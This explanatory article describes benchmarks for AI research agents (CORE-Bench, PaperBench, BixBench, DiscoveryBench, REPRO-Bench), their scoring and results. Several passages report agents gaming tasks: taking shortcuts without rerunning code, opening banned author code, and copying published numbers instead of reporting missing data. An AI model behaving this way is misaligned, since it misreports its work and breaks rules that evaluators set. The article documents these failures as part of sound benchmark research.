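# Benchmarks for AI agents that reproduce research and analyse data: PaperBench, CORE-Bench, BixBench and DiscoveryBench

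## What it means to reproduce a result or analyse a dataset

PaperBench, CORE-Bench, BixBench and DiscoveryBench are benchmarks for AI agents. Each is a fixed set of research tasks, and each task has a rule for scoring what the agent returns. Research groups published them in 2024 and 2025 to measure how much of a scientist's computer work an agent can do without help. That work begins after an experiment or survey has produced its data. The scientist cleans the data, chooses and runs an analysis, and decides what conclusions the output supports. Other people may later repeat these steps to check the result.

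An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It issues a command or a piece of code, reads the result, and repeats this until it submits an answer. The software that supplies the model's tools, prompts, memory and stopping rule is called a scaffold. A score always measures the model and the scaffold together. In *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) spent a few days adding hints and a format check to a general-purpose scaffold, which roughly tripled one model's score on their hardest tasks.

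### Four kinds of task

Rerunning a study means obtaining its results again with the authors' own code and data. This is the task in CORE-Bench, which draws on 90 papers with code in Python or R. The code already specifies the whole method, so the agent only has to get it to run and find the right number in the output.

Rebuilding means obtaining the results again with new code written from the paper's description. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) give the agent a machine-learning paper and forbid it to look at the authors' code. The method already exists, but the agent has only a prose description of it. Such descriptions leave out details, so Starace and colleagues had to supplement each paper with clarifications from its original authors.

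In the third kind of task, the agent analyses data to answer a set question. The research organisation FutureHouse and collaborators released BixBench, a benchmark of this kind for biological data, in 2025. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), which presents an agent for such work, reports that BixBench has 205 questions across 61 scenarios. Some scenarios repeat a published analysis and others need a new one. The agent's freedom also varies, because a question can specify variables, methods and adjustments, as *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) notes.

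*DiscoveryBench* (Majumder, Surana and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can find a hypothesis in data. The agent gets one or more datasets, a description of the columns and a goal, and must state a relationship that the data support. The tasks are much narrower than an open-ended search. *DiscoveryBench* defines each target hypothesis as a relationship between variables in some context, hides one of those parts, and turns the rest into the goal. One goal concerns the effect of urban land use on the spread of introduced plants in Catalonia, so the agent already knows the place and the variables and has to find the relationship. The tasks are therefore close to set questions, except that the answer is a statement about the world and the agent must work out which columns the goal refers to ("land use" means a column on habitat type).

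In all four benchmarks, the makers have the right answer before the agent starts because they need it to score the agent's work. An agent can therefore get full marks without finding anything the makers did not already know.

### "Reproduce" and "replicate"

Researchers disagree about what "reproduce" and "replicate" mean. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, sorted several dozen publications by their usage and found that some authors treat the words as synonyms. Others follow a convention that goes back to Jon Claerbout, whose seismology group at Stanford wanted colleagues to be able to regenerate a paper's figures with a single command. In this convention, reproducing a result means running the original code on the original data, and replicating it means reaching the same finding with new data. Still others reverse the two definitions.

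Official definitions also conflict. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) follows Claerbout. The Association for Computing Machinery's 2016 definitions reversed the terms, so that an independent group "replicates" a result with the original authors' materials and "reproduces" it with its own.

The benchmark papers also use these terms inconsistently. Siegel and colleagues use "reproduce" for running supplied code. Starace and colleagues use "replicate" for coding a paper from scratch, which the computing society had called reproducing, and "reproduce" for running the agent's finished code on a fresh machine. "Rerunning" is a plainer word for running supplied code, and "rebuilding" for coding a paper from scratch. "Reproduce" can then be used loosely for getting a published result again by either route.

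### Why rerunning is hard even for people

Even with the code and data, rerunning an analysis is often not straightforward, mainly because scientific code depends on libraries, packages of functions that other people maintain and change. A script from 2017 may call a function that the current version of a library no longer contains, and if the authors did not record which version they used, whoever reruns the script has to guess. Siegel and colleagues list other causes: a different processor or operating system, old libraries that fail on new hardware, and results that vary from run to run.

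The usual remedy is a container, which packages the code with the libraries and system files it needs, so that the code runs much the same way on another machine. Docker, the most common tool for this, builds a container from a text file of instructions called a Dockerfile, which most authors do not supply.

Siegel and colleagues collected earlier studies in which people tried to reproduce results with the materials available. People failed in 3 of 17 cases in medicine, 10 of 28 in machine learning, 16 of 25 in psychology and 311 of 601 in computer systems. These numbers rest on different standards. For machine learning, Siegel and colleagues read the reports from a 2022 challenge in which independent researchers tested published papers. They counted a paper as fully reproduced if all its main claims held, even if the numbers differed slightly, and 18 of the 28 papers with code and data passed.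 In six cases the testers failed even though they had talked to the original authors.

The psychology figure makes reproducibility look worse than it was. The review *Incentivising research data sharing* reports that results from nine of the 25 articles could be reproduced without the authors' help and results from six more with it, which leaves ten failures. The main obstacle was unclear reporting of the analysis.

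Fully automatic attempts do much worse. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022) ran more than 9,000 files in the statistical language R from a public repository, and 74% stopped with an error. After a program repaired common faults, such as file paths that existed only on the author's computer, 56% still failed. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) automatically ran notebooks, which are files that combine code with its output and commentary. They installed the declared libraries for 10,388 notebooks, of which 1,203 ran to the end and 879 gave the original results.

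A simple script stops at the first error, but a person can read the message and try an older version of a library. An agent can in principle do the same, which is much of the practical reason for testing agents on this task.

The best evidence on how rerunning compares with rebuilding comes from *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026). The team sampled 600 papers and could get the authors' data for only 146. Its analysts matched every reported statistic in 75.0% of papers when they had both data and code, 43.2% when they had the data but wrote new code from the paper's description, and 11.0% when they also had to assemble the dataset from its original sources.

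I would not put much weight on the exact size of these gaps.

The data-only group had about 22 papers, so its true rate could plausibly be between 26% and 63%. Authors who share their code may also be more careful. The gap also depends on how strict the comparison is. When Miske and colleagues accepted results within 15% of the original, the rates rose to 88.1% with code and 72.9% without, which halved the gap.

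Journal rules requiring authors to share data and code seem to matter a great deal for reproducibility. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* covers 110 articles from leading journals with such rules, and more than 85% of the published claims were reproduced. By contrast, re-creating published analyses from public data for *DiscoveryBench* took up to 90 person-hours per dataset, and about 30% of the attempts failed.

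CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code Siegel and colleagues had managed to run themselves, so it never tests agents on studies that nobody can rerun.

### One study, five tasks

Imagine a study of a bacterium in 60 flasks. The researchers vary the temperature and the sugar, measure how fast the cells grow and how active each gene is, and write a script to analyse the measurements. In their paper they report that extra sugar speeds growth only above 30 °C. They also have a simulation model of the flask, which computes hour by hour how the sugar spreads through the liquid and how the cells use it up. No real study would suit every benchmark, since PaperBench takes only machine-learning papers, but the tasks would look like this:

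- In CORE-Bench the agent would receive the script, the data and a note on how to run them, and would have to report a number from the output, such as the slope of growth against sugar in the warm flasks.
- In PaperBench it would receive the paper without the script, and would have to write code that produces the paper's results when someone starts it on a fresh machine.
- For DiscoveryBench the input would be the table of measurements, a description of its columns and a goal ("How does sugar affect growth at different temperatures?"), and the answer would be a sentence that states the relationship and where it holds.
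- A BixBench task would supply the gene-activity files and a question, such as how many genes are more active at 35 °C than at 25 °C, and the agent would return the number.
- In a simulation benchmark the agent would get the simulator and a description of the flask, and would have to set up the model, run it and return a computed quantity, such as the hour at which the sugar runs out.

Real simulation tasks can also require a verdict. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a claim from a paper, the paper itself and sometimes supporting files, and must produce evidence for or against the claim.

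If the script contains a mistake, such as two swapped temperature labels, an agent that reruns it gets the wrong slope but full marks, because CORE-Bench compares the answer with the code's output and does not test whether the paper is right. Rebuilding the analysis correctly would give a different slope, and the agent would lose marks for not matching the paper.

### From an answer to a score

A program can easily mark a single number by checking whether it equals the reference answer or falls within an allowed range. BixBench uses both checks, and it uses a language model to mark answers that can be worded in several ways. It also has a multiple-choice version, in which a separate language model chooses one of the listed options based on the agent's work (*Rethinking the AI Scientist*, 2026).

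Rebuilt code is harder to mark because it can be partly right. PaperBench therefore uses a rubric, a list or tree of separately marked requirements whose weighted results give the score. For example, if "the code fits the growth model" has weight 1 and "the slope matches the paper" has weight 3, an agent that meets only the first requirement scores 1/4.

An expert can take tens of hours to mark one PaperBench submission, so Starace and colleagues use a language model, called an LLM judge, to do the marking. DiscoveryBench also uses an LLM judge, to check whether two differently worded hypotheses mean the same thing.

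Both benchmarks also use a measure called F1, which compares a list of returned items with the list of right ones. Let P be the share of returned items that are right and R the share of right items that are returned. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the correct hypothesis about the flasks involves temperature, sugar and growth rate, and the agent names sugar, growth rate, acidity and flask size. Two of the agent's four variables are correct, so P = 0.50, and it has found two of the three correct variables, so R = 0.67. F1 is then 0.57. An agent that named all 20 columns in the table would have an R of 1, but its P would be 3/20 and its F1 only 0.26, so padding the list lowers the score. DiscoveryBench applies F1 to contexts and variables in this way. In PaperBench, Starace and colleagues use F1 to measure how well the judge's verdicts agree with those of human experts.

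The table compares the four original benchmarks. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) is a larger successor to BixBench. In it, the agent works from raw data and returns artifacts, the data files that an analysis produces, and a program compares them with the published ones.

| Benchmark | Date and makers | Fields | What the agent gets | What it must return | Kind of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
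| DiscoveryBench | July 2024; Allen Institute for AI, OpenLocus, University of Massachusetts Amherst | Sociology, biology, humanities, economics, engineering, meta-science | Datasets, column descriptions, a goal | A hypothesis in words | Match with the reference hypothesis, 0 to 100, from an LLM judge's comparisons |
| CORE-Bench | September 2024; Princeton University | Computer science, social science, medicine | Code, data and instructions; at easier levels also a Dockerfile or the finished output | Answers to questions about the code's output | Share of tasks with every question right |
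| BixBench | 2025; FutureHouse and collaborators | Biology, mainly the analysis of genes and their activity | Data files and a question | A short answer | Share of answers right, by exact match, range or LLM judge |
| PaperBench | April 2025; OpenAI | Machine learning | A paper and clarifications, without the authors' code | A code repository with a script that runs everything | Weighted share of rubric requirements met, marked by an LLM judge |

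## Rerunning the authors' code: CORE-Bench

When CORE-Bench came out in September 2024, the best agent solved about a fifth of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 one agent solved 95% of them. Better models explain only part of this rise, because the last big jump came from switching scaffolds and correcting the grading.

### The papers and the questions

Someone has to rerun a paper's code successfully before the paper can serve as a test, and for an ordinary paper that can take a few hours. Siegel and colleagues avoided much of this work by taking their papers from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish "capsules". A capsule bundles a study's code and data with a container, so a visitor can rerun the study on the site with one click.

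The site held 5,090 capsules, and Siegel and colleagues kept 90: 37 from computer science, 28 from social science and 25 from medicine. Three of their ten criteria set the scope by requiring that the paper be publicly accessible, belong to one of the three fields and have its code in Python or R. The other seven kept the tasks manageable. Each capsule had to contain a README (a text file of instructions), take up less than 10 GB, finish in under 45 minutes on CodeOcean's hardware and start with a fairly simple command. Its results had to be clearly labelled, vary little between runs and be reproducible on the team's own machines. One rejected capsule printed a probability of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second.

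Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that many papers would fail these criteria. They wanted tasks that a good enough agent could complete, so that a low score would be due to the agent and not to a paper that can't be reproduced.

For each capsule, Siegel and colleagues wrote one to eight questions about the output of a successful run, 181 in all. Some answers are in text, such as a neural network's test accuracy after ten rounds of training. Others are in a figure, such as the correlation between two sensor readings in a plot of kitchen air quality. Just under half of the papers have only questions about figures. They set aside 45 papers for developing agents and 45 for testing them.

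### Three levels of difficulty

Each paper gives three tasks, which makes 270. The questions stay the same, and the levels differ in what the agent receives:

- **Easy:** the agent gets the complete output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it.
- **Medium:** it gets the Dockerfile and instructions for using it. It has to run the code and then find the answers.
- **Hard:** it gets the code, the data and the README, but no Dockerfile. It has to work out which libraries the code needs, install them, find the right command, run it and then find the answers.

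The Hard level is closest to what a researcher faces after downloading someone else's code, and nearly all later work reports only this level. The other two levels help locate the cause of a failure. For example, an agent that does well on Medium but badly on Hard can use a terminal and read results but struggles to set up the software.

### How the marking works

The agent writes its answers into a file, and a program compares them with the reference answers. A task counts as solved only if every answer is right. At least one answer in each task is hard to guess, such as a decimal number, so an agent should not be able to pass just by guessing easier answers, such as the colour of a line.

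The rule is strict for papers with many questions. An agent that got each question right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only 43% of tasks with eight questions.

Some code also gives slightly different numbers on each run, usually because it draws random numbers. This affects 17 of the 181 questions. To allow for this, Siegel and colleagues ran every capsule three times and computed a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the result of one more run 95% of the time if the results follow a normal distribution. An answer inside the interval counts as correct.

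Several of the benchmark's makers later published the calculation as computer code, in a follow-up by Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. In ordinary notation the interval is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n).

Here n is the number of runs, m is their mean and s is their sample standard deviation (dividing by n − 1). The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and is 4.30 for three runs.

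Suppose the three runs give accuracies of 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83. Then m is 0.82 and s is 0.01, so the margin is 4.30 × 0.01 × 1.155, or about 0.05. The interval is 0.77 to 0.87, so an agent that reports 0.79 passes even though all three reference runs gave higher accuracies.

The interval is this wide because three runs give only a rough estimate of how much the results vary. With very many runs and the same standard deviation, t would fall to 1.96 and the interval would shrink to about 0.80 to 0.84.

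The formula has the opposite problem when all three runs agree exactly. Then s is zero and the interval is a single point, so an agent that reports 0.8200001 instead of 0.82 fails. Most of the questions have answers that are the same in every run. The flaw made little difference while agents rarely produced a number, but it mattered a great deal in 2025.

### The first results, in 2024

Siegel and colleagues tested AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold to which they added a tool for reading images, and CORE-Agent, their adaptation of AutoGPT with hints and a format check. They ran both scaffolds with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and stopped any attempt that cost more than $4. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved.

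| Scaffold and model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o | 60.0 | 57.8 | 21.5 |
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o-mini | 44.4 | 32.6 | 16.3 |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o | 35.6 | 37.8 | 6.7 |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o-mini | 8.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

CORE-Agent with GPT-4o scored almost as well when it had to run a prepared container as when it was given the output. Its score fell much more when it had to install the software itself.

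In one such failure, a script needed a component called MultiSpreading from a library for modelling how things spread through networks. The script needed version 0.6 of the library, but the agent installed version 0.14.4, which no longer had that component. The agent worked out that an older version might help and searched the web for the right one, but its budget ran out first. A person without further documentation might also have struggled.

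A bigger budget would not have helped much. On the development papers, raising the limit from $4 to $10 lifted GPT-4o's score from 26% to 31%. Successful attempts cost $0.54 on average and failures cost $2.59, because an agent that got stuck tended to stay stuck. In the MultiSpreading case, the agent also tried to open the paper's page on CodeOcean, and failed only because the site needs JavaScript. Siegel and colleagues blocked the site in the version they released.

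The same agent also missed 40% of the Easy tasks, which supplied the code's output and so required no installation. At that level, it correctly answered 88% of the text questions and 59% of the figure questions. It sometimes misread a plot or opened the wrong one. When asked for a p-value, for example, it looked at two figures from a folder of more than a dozen and took its answer from one of them.

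Agents also did much better on Python papers than on R papers. Siegel and colleagues suggest this is because R packages take longer to install and many R capsules produce a whole manuscript as a PDF, which the agent then has to search. Computer science papers are mostly in Python, so the effect of the language is hard to separate from that of the field.

CORE-Agent with GPT-4o, which averaged 21% on the Hard tasks, also had inconsistent results from one attempt to the next. Over three attempts, it solved 31% of the tasks at least once but only 9% every time.

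### Solved in December 2025

Over the next year, the Princeton group ran newer models on the 45 test papers as part of a wider project, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares models on the same scaffolds. The scores did not rise steadily. With CORE-Agent, GPT-4.1 reached 33% on Hard, while the newer GPT-5, on a medium reasoning setting, reached 27%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result, 51%, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, then scored 42%.

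Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, ran Opus 4.5 on the same tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, and it scored 78%. He also told the Princeton group that some of the marking looked wrong. The group spent three days checking, and on 3 December Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's makers, announced the outcome in a note, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025).

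The group found grading errors in nine tasks. For eight of them, it checked the agent's answers by hand and marked them correct. Some had been marked wrong because of the zero-width interval, which counted a tiny rounding difference as a mistake. Others were valid answers to loosely worded questions, but the benchmark's makers had not expected them. The group dropped the ninth task because its code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works. These changes raised the score from 78% to 95%. Two failures remained. In one, the agent could not resolve the dependencies, and in the other it picked the wrong result.

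The 95% is not comparable with earlier scores. This run is the only one on the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, with a hand-marked score as well as an automatic one. The 51% for Opus 4.1 is an automatic score, and some of the older agents probably lost marks to the same errors.

The group had checked only answers that the program marked wrong, so its corrections could only raise scores. An agent might also have passed a task without rerunning anything, and Nadgir and colleagues later looked for this too. They used language models to search the agents' logs for suspicious steps, then checked the flagged cases by hand. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, with four tasks in both groups, and had to edit or remove 31 of the 45 tasks.

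Some of the shortcuts were very simple. For one question, an agent could guess the label of the blue line in a plot because the plotting library assigns colours in a fixed order. For another, it could get the required count by filtering the rows of a supplied data file. Agents in 2024 rarely got far enough to find such shortcuts, or to give a correct answer that the program rejected.

The repaired version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, ten of them new. Scores are still close to the maximum. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 with CORE-Agent, and several set-ups of OpenAI's models solved 38. Nadgir and colleagues also tested agents on 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, two fields that the original leaves out. OpenAI models in Codex CLI, the company's own programming scaffold, scored between 84% and 100% on these tasks. The results still support the conclusion that agents can do this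 kind of task, although the evidence for it in December 2025 was weaker than it looked.

### Why the scaffold made such a difference

The jump from 42% to 78% came from changing the scaffold alone. Other Claude models gained less from the same change, and one lost. These are the automatic scores on Hard, in percent, that Kapoor reported:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
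| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 | +36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 | +18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 | +14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 42 | −9 |

Kapoor was not sure why, but offered two guesses. Anthropic may have trained the 4.5 models to work especially well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones.

Later results do not fit either guess very well. On the repaired tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 82% with CORE-Agent and 90% with Claude Code, which narrowed the gap from 36 points to 8 (three tasks). The newer Opus 4.6 did better with CORE-Agent (100%) than with Claude Code (92%). If detailed instructions held back strong models, Opus 4.6 should also have done worse with CORE-Agent.

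This comparison is also flawed, because Nadgir and colleagues allowed CORE-Agent five hours per task and the other scaffolds 45 minutes, and five of Claude Code's seven failures were timeouts. They had also loosened the marking. Still, a good part of the original gap seems likely to have come from the old tasks and set-up rather than a lasting mismatch between the model and CORE-Agent.

The logs show that the scaffold affects, among other things, how a model reads results. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 took only 3% of its answers from an image of a figure and otherwise relied on numbers available as text. In CORE-Agent, it used an image 62% of the time. Answers read from images were right 93% of the time after the code ran cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the original code and was looking for another way to get an answer. Opus 4.6 read images in 31% of its CORE-Agent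 runs, half as often as Opus 4.5, which may partly explain why it did so well there.

Scaffolds also differ in how the agent handles broken code. Codex CLI found the cause of the error and made a targeted fix in 82% of cases, compared with 49% for CORE-Agent. Agents that made targeted fixes succeeded 95% of the time, while those that abandoned the authors' code and wrote their own succeeded 68% of the time. The difference was just as large among the 26 papers on which agents had tried both, which suggests that it isn't due to harder tasks pushing agents into rewriting.

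OpenAI's GPT-5.4 shows the combined effect, with scores of 95% in Codex CLI and 51% in CORE-Agent. In one task under CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. The model searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex CLI, the same model ran the script, traced a crash to a limit on file path length, changed one setting and completed the task.

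Even the scaffold's version can affect an agent's score. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher with one release of Codex CLI than with a later one, which issued fewer commands and stopped sooner.

None of this explains why Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, because Nadgir and colleagues did not retest the older models. The safest reading is that a scaffold can halve a capable model's score, and that nobody can yet predict which models will be affected.

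### Papers that come without a prepared environment

A high score on CORE-Bench might only mean that agents can rerun studies that are easy to rerun. The code for every paper in it had already been rerun successfully, and came from a site that packages code for that purpose. Research code elsewhere is often untidy, and some published results cannot be reproduced at all.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested the first of these difficulties. The researchers chose 54 papers from political science, sociology, psychology and communication, with code in R, Python or Stata, a commercial statistics program. They took the files from five public repositories. Many had missing libraries, or file paths that worked only on the author's computer, and the researchers left these faults in place. They removed titles, authors' names and result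 files so that the agent could not recognise the paper or copy its answers. They also switched off web search.

They wrote 221 questions about the papers' main findings. For ten of them, the right answer is "No Data" because the data are not available. For the rest, they ran the code three times and kept a result only if it matched the published one every time.

Claude Code with Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% of the questions correctly and got every question right for 78.0% of the papers. For Codex CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 62.1% and 35.8%. Most of the difference came from getting the code to run. Claude Code always succeeded, while Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the questions. Codex scored lower even though it had extra instructions on fixing broken dependencies and paths. With Claude Code's prompt, it scored 47.2%.

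The best agents can therefore cope with untidy code. But this addresses only half of the objection, because the researchers had already obtained nearly every answer from the same files. The prompt also named the main scripts to run, whereas CORE-Bench Hard requires the agent to work out which ones to run.

The Codex result is harder to interpret because the same model in the same scaffold solved 97% of the tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1, where it had full access to the web. The two studies used different papers, prompts and permissions, and it is not clear which of these explain the different scores.

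Alizadeh and colleagues also ran both agents on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench. With the original files, both got every question right. After they removed identifying details from the files, Claude Code fully solved 81% of the papers and Codex 69%. The researchers conclude that the agents had partly been looking up or inferring answers from the names and titles.

That may be right, but another possibility is that editing names inside scripts and folders broke some of the code. The share of questions Codex failed to answer rose from zero to 16.7%, which accounts for most of its 23.5-point drop.

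Memorisation is unlikely to explain the scores on the new benchmark. Claude Code did as well on papers published after its training data ended (96.2% of questions) as on earlier ones (93.3%). When the researchers asked it to identify the papers from the anonymised files, it got the title, authors, journal and year all correct for only 11%.

The ten "No Data" questions gave the most worrying result. Both agents answered all ten correctly when they had only the code and data. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these questions fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%. The agents tended to copy the number from the paper instead of reporting that they could not compute it. Adding the paper still slightly raised both agents' overall scores, so the problem was not visible in those scores.

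In a further test, the prompt told the agents to try other defensible analyses and choose the one closest to the published result. Accuracy on the same ten questions was then 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. Alizadeh and colleagues present this as the effect of pressure to confirm a result, which fits Codex's score. But the agents had the paper in this test too, and Claude Code did no worse than when it had the paper without the pressure. Access to the published answer seems to be what lowered its accuracy. Ten questions are too few for precise percentages, but anyone using an agent to check a paper would do well to withhold the paper until the code has run.

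### Papers whose results may not hold

In practice, a person checking a paper does not know beforehand whether the code will run or the result will match. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised trial under roughly these conditions. Five researchers tried to rerun one result from each of 20 papers, ten in machine learning and ten in social science. Nobody had first confirmed that all 20 results could be reproduced. The researchers had help from GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI in half of the 50 sessions.

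Sessions without the agent took 2.1 times as long as sessions with it. Five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit, and none of those with it did. The agent did all the work by itself in 19 of its 25 sessions. In machine learning, at least one attempt matched the published number for eight of the ten papers. For one of the other two, no attempt gave a usable result.

The researchers who took part also wrote the study and knew when they had the agent's help, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain. The trial also had no independent record of what the code should produce, and it could not show whether a mismatch came from an error by the agent or an error in the paper.

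A benchmark with known faults can show this. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *REPRO-Bench*, collected 112 social science papers for which experts had already published a report on reproducibility. Of these, 92 came from the large check of economics and political science articles in which most claims held up. The other 20 came from sources chosen for their problems, including a database of retracted papers. The agent gets the paper, the code and data, and a list of the main findings, and has to return one score:

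| Score | Meaning | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main findings do not come out again | 20 |
| 2 | The code has minor errors or inconsistencies | 36 |
| 3 | The paper has minor reporting errors, such as wrong rounding | 8 |
| 4 | The main findings come out again in full | 48 |

This task differs from CORE-Bench's. The agent has to rerun the analysis, compare the output with the paper, and notice mistakes in code that runs successfully. One paper in the set received a score of 2 because of a minor inconsistency in how it coded missing values for gender, although this did not affect its findings.

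Hu and colleagues tested three existing agents with GPT-4o. The best, CORE-Agent, gave the right score for 21.4% of the papers. Guessing at random among the four scores would give 25%, and CORE-Agent did worse because it returned no valid score for more than half of the papers. Hu and colleagues then improved it by adding a step-by-step plan, warnings about common errors and an instruction to write down a provisional score at the start. The improved version, REPRO-Agent, gave the right score for 36.6% of the papers.

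Random guessing is too weak a baseline, though. An agent that gave all 112 papers a 4 without opening any files would be right for 48 of them (42.9%), which is better than REPRO-Agent did.

A later system, *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), does slightly better. It has one agent set up the software, another run the code and save its results, and another compare these with the paper. Also using GPT-4o, it got 44.6% right, two more papers than always answering 4 would. Zhang and colleagues also found problems in 13 of the benchmark's 112 entries. On their corrected version, the system scored 50.9%, against 45.5% for always answering 4. Its accuracy there ranged from 75% on the papers easiest to run to 33% on the hardest.

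On the original benchmark, PaperRepro correctly gave a score of 1, meaning irreproducible, to 17 of the 20 papers whose findings cannot be reproduced, but it also gave a 1 to 32 papers whose findings can. When it declared a paper irreproducible, it was therefore right only about a third of the time. In most of the wrong cases, the agent had failed to install the software, had run the wrong script or had run the scripts in the wrong order, and then attributed the failure to the paper. It rarely recognised smaller faults, giving the right score to 14% of the papers that deserved a 2 and 11% of those that deserved a 3.

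These REPRO-Bench results all come from GPT-4o, the model that solved 21% of CORE-Bench Hard in 2024, so they are weak evidence of how current agents would do. An agent that can nearly always get code to run should raise far fewer false alarms, but it is less clear that it would detect its own failures. Nadgir and colleagues had five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, rate their confidence after each task in CORE-Bench v1.1. The models solved 93% of the tasks but gave an average confidence of 32%, and these ratings were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

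## Rebuilding a machine-learning paper from its text: PaperBench

PaperBench gives the agent a machine-learning paper without the code that CORE-Bench supplies. The agent has to write the whole project from scratch and run the experiments, which Starace and colleagues estimate would take a human expert at least several days. Scores have risen much more slowly than on CORE-Bench, and in 2026 good agents still earned only about a third of the marks on the full benchmark.

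### From the paper to a submission

The 20 papers come from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, where the organisers had chosen all 20 for talks or special mention. Starace and colleagues used GPT-4o for a first screening, then read a random selection of the papers that passed. They left out papers that needed several machines, new data from human participants or a closed model such as GPT-4, and papers that gave too little detail to rebuild from. They also wanted an author of each paper to help write the marking scheme, and contacted 42 authors before 20 had agreed.

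A run has five steps:

1. The agent receives the paper, a set of clarifications from its authors and a list of blocked web addresses. The clarifications also rule some parts of the paper out of scope.
2. The agent works in a container with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip on which researchers train neural networks. It can browse the web, install packages and download datasets, but it must not open the authors' code or anyone else's attempt to rebuild the paper.
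3. It submits a code repository of at most 1 GB, which must contain a script called `reproduce.sh` that runs all the experiments.
4. The benchmark's software copies the repository to a fresh machine with one GPU and runs the script there.
5. An LLM judge marks the code and the output of that run against a rubric that the agent has not seen.

The fresh run is a clean replay, a rerun of the submitted workflow from the start in a new environment, with marks given only for what that run produces. It exposes code that worked only because of something the agent had installed on its own machine. It also makes typed-in numbers harder to pass off as results, because the judge looks for results only in the run's log and in files the run created or changed.

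Starace and colleagues hide the rubric so that agents don't write code to fit the marking scheme. The agent therefore has to decide which of the paper's results matter most. It learns from the instructions that marks depend on importance to the paper's main contributions, that experiments introduced only in an appendix don't count, and that results need only match the paper's general trends, within a reasonable margin.

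Starace and colleagues enforced the ban on the authors' code by searching the agents' logs for blocked addresses and checking the hits by hand. They found violations in 10 of 646 runs, six of them by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and scored those runs 0.

### A tree of 8,316 requirements

Each rubric is a tree whose root is a general requirement that the submission reproduces the paper's core contributions. Starace and colleagues split this into narrower requirements, and split those again, until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The judge marks only these narrowest requirements, called leaves, as pass or fail. For example, a leaf for a reinforcement-learning paper requires the code to sort rewards into 32 bins by rescaling them to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down.

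The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, of three types. The leaves in the table come from a paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget when someone corrects its mistakes.

| Type of leaf | Number | What the judge checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | 3,674 | Whether the source code looks like a correct implementation | There is code that runs a particular model on a test set and marks its answers |
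| Execution | 4,076 | Whether `reproduce.sh` ran that part successfully | The script ran the forecasting method without one of its components in every set-up and recorded the scores |
| Result match | 566 | Whether the output agrees with the paper | Leaving out that component lowers the average score in every set-up |

The goal is to match the paper's results, but a rubric with only result leaves would give an agent that had rebuilt nine tenths of an experiment the same score as one that had done nothing. The other two types of leaf give credit for partial progress. Code leaves alone would not be enough either, because nobody can reliably tell whether a large program is correct just by reading it.

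Each requirement has a weight that reflects its importance relative to the others under the same parent. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, calculated from the leaves up to the root.

Suppose a paper proposes a training method and compares it with an older one. The root has two branches, the new method with weight 3 and the comparison with weight 1. The first branch has four equally weighted leaves, of which the agent meets three, so it scores 0.75. The second has two, of which the agent meets one, so it scores 0.5. The score for the paper is

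(3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5) / (3 + 1) = 2.75 / 4 = 0.6875, or 68.75%.

The agent met four of the six leaves, or 66.7%, but the leaves don't count equally. A leaf's share of the final score is the product of the weight shares on the path from the root to that leaf. Each leaf in the first branch counts for 3/4 × 1/4, or 18.75 percentage points, and each leaf in the second counts for 1/4 × 1/2, or 12.5 points.

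The benchmark's main score is the average of the scores on its 20 papers, so each paper counts for 5% regardless of its rubric's size. The rubric for a paper on neural networks that solve physics equations has 1,963 leaves, 1,815 of them execution leaves, while the rubric for a paper on generative models has 69 leaves.

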